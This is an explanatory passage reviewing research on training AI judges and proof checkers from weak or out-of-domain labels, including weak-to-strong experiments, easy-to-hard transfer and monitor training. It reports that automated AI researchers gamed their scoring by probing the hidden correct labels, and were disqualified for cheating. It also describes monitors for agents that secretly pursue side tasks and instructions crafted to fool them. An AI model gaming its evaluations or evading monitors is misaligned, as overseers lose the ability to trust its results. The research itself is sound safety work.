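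On OMNI-MATH, where the problems are harder still, the trust function kept 416 of the smallest teacher's 2,749 labels. More than half of these came from the easiest of five difficulty bands, which contained only 12% of the problems. About 80% of the labels kept from this band were correct. The two hardest bands contained two thirds of the problems, but the trust function kept only 51 labels from them, and just 10 of those were correct. The overall purity of 0.69 therefore depends mostly on easy problems and overstates how reliable the kept labels are on hard ones.

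### The chain on chess puzzles

If a student trained on filtered labels outperforms its teacher, it can become the next teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of such models on chess puzzles, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, training each student on 50,000 puzzles.

| How the largest student learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Smallest teacher, no filter | 38.1% |
| Chain of teachers, no filter | 39.1% |
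| Correct labels for random puzzles | 40.0% |
| Smallest teacher, with filter | 44.1% |
| Chain of teachers, with filter | 48.2% |

The chain made little difference without the filter but a substantial difference with it. Filtered machine labels did better than correct ones, but the filter also chose which puzzles the student learned from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the smallest teacher's filtered labels with correct labels for the same puzzles, the student solved 43.6%, almost the same as before. The chosen puzzles were easier than average, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the student solved only 35.9% when trained on unfiltered labels for random puzzles of the same difficulty.

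This chain didn't extend a model beyond its labelled cases. The trust function learned from puzzles in the same collection as the ones it scored, and the first teacher had already trained on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles. Each new teacher has its own hidden states, so it needs its own trust function, trained on correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't say outright whether they used fresh labelled puzzles at each link, but they chose chess because the collection was large enough to train trust functions and students over several rounds, which suggests they did. In a target domain without labels, the second link would have to reuse labels from the source domain, and the researchers didn't test whether that works.

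Transfer also fails when the task format changes. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, which is close to guessing, yet its calibration error was only about 3 percentage points. Checking calibration alone would not reveal this failure, because a filter can be well calibrated but useless for choosing labels if it gives every answer nearly the same score, close to the teacher's average accuracy.

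### The filter as a second judge

Every filter, like CARE's classifier, is a judge that has to work outside its source domain. Some researchers use ordinary judges as filters. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a large reward model chose training labels about as well as the trust function did.

A trust function that could reliably identify wrong verdicts on research proofs would already be a good checker of research proofs, because there are only two possible verdicts. If it gives a verdict of "correct" only a 20% chance of being right, then "flawed" has an 80% chance. In chess, by contrast, knowing that a move is wrong isn't enough to identify the right one. The trust function might well be a better checker than the teacher, since it can use information that the teacher's verdict doesn't reflect. But its developers would still need to know whether what it learned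 from school proofs holds for research proofs.

Filtering also works against the loop's purpose of moving towards the target domain. In the sky and mathematics experiments, the filters kept mostly cases that the teacher already handled well. A checker retrained on such cases would learn mainly from research proofs that resemble school proofs. Developers can detect part of this problem without ground truth, because a sharp fall in coverage from one stage to the next suggests the step was too large. But coverage can stay high if the teacher is confidently wrong.

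A sample of correct labels from the target domain would help a great deal. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how to use one to set the threshold. If a fraction *r* of the *n* sample labels above a threshold are wrong, then with 90% probability the true error rate above it is at most

*r* + √(ln 10 / 2*n*)

With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles and a target of at most 10% wrong labels, this rule kept 16% of the unlabelled puzzles. The guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. No threshold met the target after a strict correction for having tried 3,000 of them.

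Checking a single threshold needs fewer labels. If experts checked 300 research proofs whose verdicts had passed the filter and found 5% of the verdicts wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would be 11%.

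## Why a student can be more accurate than its labels

Filtering removes some of a teacher's wrong labels before the student sees them. A student can also become more accurate than the labels that remain, but only if something makes the wrong ones harder to learn than the right ones. In the best-developed theory, they are harder to learn because the student is required to treat similar cases alike.

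### How neighbours outvote a wrong label

Suppose 24 sound proofs are arranged in a circle, and each is a close variant of its four neighbours, the two before it and the two after it. The teacher labels 17 of the proofs "correct" and 7 "flawed". The student's penalty is one point for each proof on which it disagrees with the teacher, plus one point for each pair of neighbours it labels differently.

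Suppose no two of the seven mislabelled proofs are neighbours. Copying the mistakes gives a penalty of 28 points, because each one conflicts with four neighbours. Labelling all 24 proofs "correct" gives a penalty of only seven points, for disagreeing with the teacher. This is the lowest possible penalty, so the student makes no errors even though 29% of its labels were wrong.

Now suppose the seven mislabelled proofs are in a row. Most of their neighbours also have wrong labels, and only three pairs of neighbours at each end of the row have conflicting labels. The student now copies the mistakes, because copying them adds six points to its penalty and correcting them still adds seven.

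The theory rules out the second arrangement by assuming expansion. A class of cases has expansion factor *c* if every small enough set of its cases, together with all their neighbours in the class, is at least *c* times as large as the set alone. In the circle, one proof and its neighbours total five proofs, a factor of 5. The row of seven and its neighbours total only 11, a factor of about 1.6.

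In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved what expansion implies for a student's accuracy. They start from a set of permitted changes to a case, such as cropping a photograph or adding a little noise, and call two cases neighbours if permitted changes can turn both into the same thing. They also assume separation, which means that permitted changes rarely alter the correct label. Let μ be the share of cases for which at least one permitted change alters it.

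Their student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and the share of cases on which a permitted change alters its answer. If fewer than a third of the labels in every class are wrong, and *c* is above 3, then

student error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

In this formula, *c* can't exceed 1 divided by the largest share of wrong labels in any class. With *c* = 5, a teacher error of 10% and μ = 0.5%, the student's error is at most 6.25%. With *c* = 3, the bound is no lower than the teacher's own error rate.

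The proof uses the same reasoning as the circle example. If a consistent student copies a set of the teacher's mistakes, it must also be wrong about their neighbours. By expansion, the teacher labelled many of these neighbours correctly, so the student disagrees with the teacher on more cases than if it had corrected the mistakes.

Expansion needs to hold across all the cases that could occur, rather than within the training set, where two photographs are almost never close enough to be neighbours. To test whether this assumption is realistic, Wei and colleagues searched the possible outputs of an image generator for neighbours of images that a classifier got wrong. They found correctly classified images much closer to the misclassified ones than any in a training set of 100,000.

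### When the teacher is wrong about the whole target domain

After a large shift, a teacher may be wrong about far more than a third of the target cases. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) built on an earlier version of Wei and colleagues' paper to cover this situation in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*. They divide the source and target domains into subpopulations and pair each source subpopulation with a target one of the same class, for example poodles eating dog food with Labradors eating meat. The teacher has to favour the right class in every source subpopulation, but it may be wrong about every target case.

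The student uses the teacher's labels only on source cases. Among the classifiers whose answers rarely change under permitted changes in either domain, it picks the one that agrees best with the teacher. If neighbours connect the two halves of each pair, the label of the source half carries over to the target half. The bound is

target error ≤ max((*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1), 3) × 8*r*μ/γ

Here γ is the teacher's margin, the smallest gap between how often it gives the right class and how often it gives any other class in a source subpopulation. The number *r* limits how much more common a subpopulation can be in the target domain than in the source.

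Suppose there are two classes and the teacher is right 75% of the time in every source subpopulation, so γ = 0.5. With *c* = 2, *r* = 1 and μ = 0.1%, the target error is at most 4.8%. With μ = 1%, the bound rises to 48%, which is hardly better than guessing. The bound can therefore be low even with a poor teacher, but only if the permitted changes very rarely alter the correct label. The student can also satisfy the bound while getting small subpopulations entirely wrong, as long as together they make up little of the target data. For example, a proof checker could misjudge every proof in some narrow field.

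Cai, Gao and colleagues tested FixMatch on images with this kind of shift. FixMatch trains a network to give the same label to differently altered versions of an image. It outperformed, by more than 8%, methods that try to make a network represent the two domains similarly.

### Correcting labels and filling gaps

A student can improve on its teacher by correcting wrong labels or by handling cases the teacher left unlabelled. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove separate bounds for the two effects. They test both on film reviews, using a crude teacher that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label.

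A student that only counts words could put all its weight on these two words. It would then fit every label but learn nothing about the other reviews. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on a pretrained network's numerical summaries of the reviews, which are similar for reviews with similar meanings. This student could not reproduce the teacher's labels exactly, which made corrections possible.

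| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error on the reviews it labelled | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews without a label | 16% | 29% |
| Expansion from correct to wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The student's figures are the worst of five runs. It corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It did much better than guessing on the unlabelled reviews of both kinds, so a student can fill gaps in the labels even where it fails to correct its teacher's errors.

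The last row helps explain the difference. A value of 0.85 means that if a large group contains a share *u* of the correctly labelled reviews, its neighbours include at least 0.85*u* of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that treats neighbours alike, the bound for label correction is

student error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + teacher error × (1 − 1.5*c*)

where *c* is this kind of expansion. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of cases, the student disagrees with it on 10%, and *c* is 0.9. The student's error is then at most 6.5%. Without expansion, it could be as high as 20%, because the student might have copied all the teacher's mistakes and added as many of its own. In the film test, a tighter version of the bound gave 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, so it correctly indicated where correction was likely.

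### Which conditions developers can check

Developers can measure how much a student disagrees with its teacher, and how often its answer changes when they reword a case, without any ground truth. Expansion is harder to measure. Lang and colleagues needed the correct labels to separate the teacher's right answers from its wrong ones, and they created neighbours by paraphrasing the reviews with language models. Finding the group of cases with the lowest expansion takes too much computation, so they trained students on different samples and used the lowest value they found, though the true minimum may be lower.

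Checking separation also requires ground truth, because somebody has to know whether changing a case has changed its correct label. For proofs, separation and expansion conflict. If proofs that differ by a few characters are neighbours, separation fails, since replacing "<" with "≤" can break a proof. If only rewordings of the same argument are neighbours, separation holds, but the rewordings share any flaw in the argument. A checker that misses a misapplied theorem in one wording will probably miss it in the others. The wrong labels then fill the whole neighbourhood, as they did in the row of seven, and a consistent student learns them.

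Neighbouring labels can outweigh these only if the teacher rejects some nearby proofs with the same flaw, perhaps because they also contain an arithmetic slip.

### Cases with both easy and hard clues

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, base their account on cases of this kind. They assume that some cases contain an easy clue that both teacher and student can use, some a hard clue that only the student can use, and some both. The teacher uses the easy clue to label the overlapping cases correctly. The student learns from these labels what the hard clue means, and can then classify cases that contain only the hard clue. Yarowsky's classifier learned the word "cell" in much the same way from documents that also contained "life".

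The student can learn the hard clue only from proofs that contain both clues. If these make up 2% of 100,000 pseudo-labelled proofs, the student has 2,000 useful examples. On proofs that contain only the hard clue, the teacher's labels are random at best. If the teacher tends to label such proofs as correct, the student learns to treat the hard clue as a sign of a correct proof, when it is a sign of an error.

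Shin, Cooper and Sala tested the account on 19 sets of language tasks, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. They varied the share of overlapping cases in the training data. The student could do worse than its teacher when there were few overlapping cases, but it matched or slightly outperformed the teacher when there were more, and with enough of them it came close to a student trained on correct labels. In a simulation where they knew which clues each case contained, most of the improvement was on cases with only the hard clue, as the account predicts.

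Finding overlapping cases without ground truth is more difficult. The method assumes that a teacher has low confidence on cases that contain only the hard clue. From the remaining cases, it picks those whose internal representation resembles that of a low-confidence case. This worked well enough to help choose between data sources on some of the tasks. But a teacher that confidently passes every tidy proof would break the assumption, because flawed proofs with only a hard clue would look like easy cases.

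*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves the same idea for actual training. The teacher can combine evidence only linearly, and the student is a small neural network. On cases with only the hard clue, the teacher is right half the time, no better than guessing. Given enough data, and enough cases that contain both clues, the student's error on new cases falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with many of its training labels.

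The student learns the clues before it memorises individual mistakes, so its advantage over the teacher depends on when training stops. If training continues until the student fits every label, the advantage disappears. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the student's error then rose to about the teacher's level. Without correct labels, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

### Small models as teachers of large ones

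The best-known experiments on this question come from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using small language models as teachers in place of people. They reasoned that a large pretrained model may already have the relevant knowledge, so the teacher only has to show it what the task is.

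They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new cases. A large model learned from these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels for the task, to estimate the best it could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the student is as good as its teacher, and a negative value means it is worse. A value of 1 means the student is as good as it would have been with correct labels, though it may still make mistakes.

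The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions, a collection of chess puzzles, and comparisons between ChatGPT answers of the kind used to train reward models. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier.

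A change to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. It rewards the student for standing by its own answers when the teacher disagrees. With the components described in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student minimises

(1 − α) × loss on the teacher's label + α × loss on the student's own rounded answer

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the teacher gives a proof a 40% chance of being sound and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 100%. With α = 0, training pulls the student towards 40%, so it may change its verdict to "flawed". With α = 0.5, it pulls the student towards 70%, so the verdict stays "correct". This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. If it isn't, the student reinforces its own confident errors, just as in self-training.

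For chess, the best method was a chain of increasingly large models, each learning from the one before. This resembles gradual self-training, except that the models change from step to step instead of the cases. Chains don't always work this well. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate step between a weak teacher and GPT-4o mini. This kept some of the teacher's errors out of the final model, but too many remained. In the chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a chain helped little until a trust function filtered the labels.

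The results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to training a judge. Burns and colleagues remained far from closing the gap there, and no single method worked well on all three kinds of task.

Burns and colleagues also point out two ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Their pretraining text also contains people's answers to questions like those in the tests, but it may contain few or no examples of judgements beyond human ability. The researchers repeatedly checked their results against correct labels while developing their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

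### Teachers outside their own domain

The teacher models in Burns and colleagues' experiments labelled the same kind of cases they had trained on. But a teacher trained only on school mathematics would have to label unfamiliar proofs. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested how much this difference matters. They trained AlexNet, a fairly weak image classifier, on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with blur, noise and other kinds of corruption. They then trained a much stronger network on those labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the stronger network was less accurate than AlexNet.

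They also used three collections in which the shift occurs naturally: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue samples from a new hospital, and satellite images from a different period. The last row of the table shows ordinary photographs without a shift.

| Accuracy | One teacher | Student of one teacher | Student of several weighted teachers | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
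| Wildlife | 43.8% | 46.8% | 55.5% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.5% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | 26.2% | 25.7% | 31.9% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary photographs | 54.9% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 74.5% |

A student trained on one teacher's labels recovered about 60% of the gap without a shift, but almost none of it with a shift. The large gaps in the first three rows show that the student's features were good enough for much higher accuracy and that the labels were the problem.

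The fourth column shows RAVEN, the method that Jeon and colleagues propose. It uses several teachers that differ only in the random numbers they started from. Such teachers are about equally accurate on familiar cases, but their accuracy varies a lot on unfamiliar ones. The student first learns from cases on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as it continues to train. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it had no correct labels to check them against. This is probably because a better teacher's labels follow the student's own features more closely, so they are easier to fit.

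RAVEN still recovered only about a fifth of the gap on the three shifted collections. It did better at choosing between chatbot replies, where teachers trained on which replies people found more helpful had to label which were less harmful. RAVEN recovered 59% of the gap on this task, compared with 22% for an ordinary student. Choosing the best teacher can't help with a mistake that all the teachers make, and teachers trained on the same data probably share many mistakes.

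These experiments also show why PGR can be misleading. On a set of product reviews, RAVEN recovered 75% of the gap, but accuracy rose by only 2.9 percentage points, from 68.2% to 71.1%. On the wildlife photographs, it recovered 22% of the gap and accuracy rose by almost 12 points. For a judge, the remaining error rate usually matters more than the fraction of the gap recovered.

### What pretraining contributes

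If the teacher only shows the student what the task is, the student must get the knowledge it needs elsewhere. Yao, Wang and colleagues (*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026) looked for when in pretraining students begin to outperform their teachers. Their students were 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another, each with about 7 billion parameters. A model with about 1 billion parameters taught each version to judge which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful.

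The earliest versions of the student, which had the least pretraining, did worse than their teachers. Later versions overtook them, but accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues attribute this limit to errors in the teachers' labels.

Their theory describes the same pattern in a simplified model, where learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. If pretraining has brought the student close enough to the right direction, training on the teacher's labels moves it closer, until it reaches a limit that grows with the square of the teacher's bias. In simulations, students with a good start overtook the teacher quickly. But when training went on too long, their error slowly rose again towards the teacher's, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

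Yao and colleagues also tested how easily a linear classifier could read the correct answers off each version's internal state. On the harmlessness task, this explained about 90% of the variation in the accuracy of students from one of the two models. It was a better guide to student accuracy than how well the version predicted text. This is partly expected, because the students were also linear classifiers that used the same internal state. Still, the result suggests a test for judges. If a classifier trained on correct labels can't use a model's internal state to separate sound proofs from flawed ones, training on worse labels is unlikely to help. Testing this on research-level proofs would require expert verdicts, though probably fewer than training a whole judge on them.

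### Methods found by automated researchers

By 2026, AI systems were good enough at research to search for better training methods themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked separately but shared their findings and code. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Burns and colleagues had made little progress on this kind of task, called reward modelling.

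Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. After another five days, the AI researchers reached 0.97. The AI researchers' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to numerical settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own judgement before training, which was much weaker for code.

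One of the methods that apply the theories above reached 0.75 on the chat task. It scores each of the teacher's labels partly by whether similar cases have the same label, measuring similarity by the student's internal representation, and trains on the higher-scoring half. The method is therefore likely to discard a label that differs from those of similar cases, much as in the circle of proofs.

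Another method, which reached 0.78, combines the teacher's label with the student's own opinion. It first asks the untrained student for its preference in several ways, and estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of cases. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being the better one, the teacher chooses B, and the teacher is wrong in 30% of such comparisons. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

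(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so the label leans towards A. The student trains on these revised labels, and the method then repeats the estimate twice with the trained student's opinions. Much of the new information therefore comes from the student. The teacher's label counts for less where the method judges it unreliable.

Wen and colleagues also tried this method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that their way of asking for these preferences was too simple, since the model had to choose A or B without any reasoning. Anthropic describes the method as the most effective one, but it scored well below the best method in the full report, so nobody has yet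 shown whether the best method works at this scale.

The search also depended on ground truth. The AI researchers couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR score computed from those labels. Some trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next. Some changed their answer to a single test case and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher.

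Anthropic disqualified the entries that relied on cheating, and the best method's strong result on mathematics shows that it wasn't just fitted to the chat data. But a similar search for research-level checkers would need enough expert verdicts to score hundreds of attempts, and a second set of verdicts, hidden from the AI researchers, to test the winner.

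## Judges trained on easy or familiar cases

Judging an existing answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding a path through a maze requires a search, but checking a path only requires looking at each move. A long solution can also be hard to find even though every step is simple. A judge that has learned to check the steps of short solutions may therefore be able to check long ones. If so, judges could generalize further beyond their labelled cases than solvers can.

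Judging isn't always easier than solving, though. A judge has to understand the concepts involved and sometimes needs some idea of how to solve the problem. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first error in machine-written solutions. These experts hesitated whenever they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions. Some models are also better at solving than at judging, as Claude Opus 4.8 was with undergraduate proofs.

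### Easy questions as training for hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of plain transfer from easy questions to hard ones in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, grade-school word problems, and general knowledge that requires combining several facts. They measured hardness in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how difficult the question was for smaller models. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but accuracy fell as hardness rose on every measure.

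Most of the results come from Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues also tested smaller Llama 2 models, Qwen-72B and Mixtral. They either put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt or trained on 160 examples, and then measured accuracy on hard questions. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, resembles the PGR of the weak-to-strong experiments, but its baseline is the same model without examples instead of a weaker teacher:

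(with easy examples − without examples) / (with hard examples − without examples)

The share of the gap recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the difference in difficulty was very large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Easy examples can even be the better training data if experts make more mistakes on hard questions. In one experiment, Hase and colleagues added errors to the labels, at twice the rate for hard examples as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard college questions than training on hard examples did.

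These models mostly answered questions, but one training method produced something close to a judge, a linear classifier that used the model's internal state to score each possible answer and picked the one with the highest score. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. They didn't retrain any model on its own labels, and relabelling can add little where plain transfer already recovers most of the gap. People had labelled all the hard questions, and Hase and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for questions nobody can reliably answer.

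Kordi and colleagues ranked difficulty by models' own results and found much less transfer. They argue that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer because groups based on human measures of difficulty overlap, since many questions that are hard for people are easy for models.

The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and updated all of the model's parameters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on planning problems of varying complexity. Training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning.

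### Reward models for harder mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether judges generalize to harder problems better than solvers do. They used MATH competition problems, with solutions for the easy ones (levels 1 to 3) but only questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They trained both the solvers and the judges, which were reward models, on the easy levels and tested them on 500 problems from all five levels.

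They first used the reward models for reranking, or choosing among solutions a solver has already written. The best method was weighted voting, which adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose 40 solutions reach a wrong answer with an average score of 0.2, and 30 reach the correct one with an average of 0.5. The wrong answer wins a majority vote, but the correct one wins the weighted vote by 15 to 8.

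A 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% accuracy when it wrote 1,024 solutions per problem and a reward model reranked them. Solvers of this size trained on the easy levels reached at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 solutions, though the smaller number of solutions may explain part of the difference. Weighted voting had a larger advantage over majority voting on hard problems than on easy ones, and Sun and colleagues conclude that judges generalise better than solvers. But majority voting also left more room for improvement on the hard problems.

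The method also worked for programming. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 3.3% of interview-level problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 16 and a judge trained only on introductory problems chose the best one, it solved 10.7%.

Sun and colleagues then used a reward model to train a solver with 7 billion parameters. The reward for hard problems came only from the reward model, while the reward for easy ones could also depend on whether the final answer was correct. PPO and DPO are two methods of training on such rewards.

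| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewards | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy problems, no reward model | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO, all problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, easy problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, all problems, with reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

The 34.0% was slightly higher than the 33.0% of the best earlier solver trained on all five levels with reinforcement learning. But the improvement came almost entirely from easy problems. The rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on the test's roughly 260 hard problems amounts to about three more correct answers. DPO did equally well when its training included no hard problems, and much worse when it did. The reward model's scores for hard problems were good enough to choose among solutions, but these results give little reason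 to think training on those scores helped.

Sun and colleagues never retrained the reward model on its own scores, so for the judge this was a simple test of transfer. All the hard problems had known answers, and the researchers used some of those answers to choose which version of each solver to keep. Developers couldn't do this in a domain without labels.

### Where step-by-step judging fails

*ProcessBench* tests judges on problems beyond those that most of them were trained on. For each of 3,400 machine-written solutions, a judge has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The scores below combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and are low if either is low.

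| Judge | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Reward model trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first three are reward models that score each step. A program labelled Math-Shepherd's training data, counting a step as good if solutions continuing from it often reached the correct final answer. This works less well on harder problems, because models more often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The reward model trained on human step labels lost less accuracy as problems got harder, though its labels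 also came from MATH problems.

Part of Skywork's drop may come from the threshold score above which a step counts as correct, rather than from how well it ranks steps. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on grade-school problems.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) gives a more favourable example, in which a small reward model trained only on MATH outperformed a similar-sized Skywork model on both olympiad-level sets. The Skywork model scored only about 19 on each, which is a low bar. The general reasoning model did far better than any of the specialised judges, perhaps because it could work through each solution before giving a verdict.

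*ProcessBench* includes only cases that people could label. It leaves out about 30% of the original solutions because no three of up to five experts gave the same verdict, so the hardest cases to judge are probably missing from the test.

### Replacing expert labels for proofs

Since then, models have come close to perfect scores in several competitions that grade only the final answer, and research has moved on to full proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on machine-written proofs of contest problems, using experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each proof. The verifier writes a review of a proof and then scores it, and its reward is higher the closer its score is to the expert's.

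A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the flaw it reports. The researchers therefore had experts rate the reviews and trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on these ratings. It checks whether the flaws in a review exist and justify the score. Adding its rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of reviews, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of the scores.

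The two judges could then label new proofs:

1. The verifier reviews each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every review that reports a flaw, and the review counts only if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reviews give the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

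In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced expert labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure for the agreement or for the verifier's improvement over these two rounds. It is therefore unclear whether relabelling did better than keeping the earlier verifier. Experts could still judge the proofs, and they confirmed that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

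In this scheme, a low score requires a specific flaw that another judge has confirmed. A perfect score means only that no flaw was found, so a model trained on these labels can still learn the verifier's blind spots.

### Monitors trained in other domains

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, studied transfer to new subjects rather than to harder cases. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters to answer a classification question immediately with "1" or "0", and used the probability of a "1" as the score.

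| Cases | Question | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 artificial conversations | Is the user seeking help with a cyberattack or similar harm? | Training |
| 50,000 artificial conversations | Is the user seeking help with chemical weapons? | Training |
| 25,000 film reviews | Is the review positive? | Training |
| Records of AI agents in two settings, AgentDojo and RogueEval | Did the agent do something harmful that nobody asked for? | Training |
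| Records of AI agents in two other settings, IAC and BashBench | Same question | Test |
| 1,500 records of a model's reasoning about biology questions | Was the model secretly working on a second task? | Test |

The records of AI agents come from ControlArena, a collection of tests for monitors. In the two held-out settings, training on the cyber conversations alone gave 75% as much improvement as training on the other agent records. The less closely related training sets helped less in those settings.

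However, the classifier trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on the reasoning records. Martin and Roger think this is partly because the original model's scores were badly calibrated on these records. Some of the gain from training in another domain may therefore come from learning to give useful scores rather than from learning about misconduct.

Cyber conversations also helped when some agent records were available for training. Performance on the held-out settings was still improving when there were 14 times as many cyber conversations as agent records. Training the classifier on cyber conversations that contained instructions meant to fool it made the classifier harder to fool on agent records, even though the instructions appeared in a different part of the record.

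The training had two side effects. A classifier trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even when the question was only about cyberattacks. It had also partly learned to ignore the question: when Martin and Roger showed it the same kind of conversation but asked whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" to the cyberattacks. A proof checker trained to judge whether school proofs are correct could fail in the same way if its developers then asked it whether a school proof relies on an unproved assumption.

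General training in following instructions largely fixed both problems. But when the researchers mixed it with the classification training, the classification examples had little influence, because each contributed one token to the training objective while an ordinary answer contributed about 4,000. Doing the classification training first preserved most of its benefit.

### A loop without labels

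Qwen3 models classify more accurately if they reason before giving a verdict. Martin and Roger found that training on immediate verdicts improves these slower verdicts too. After an 8-billion-parameter model had trained only on immediate verdicts about cyber conversations, its AUROC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94. This suggested a way to train without any correct labels:

1. The model reasons about each case and gives a verdict.
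2. Training teaches it to give the same verdict immediately.
3. The retrained model reasons about the cases again, and its new verdicts replace the old ones.

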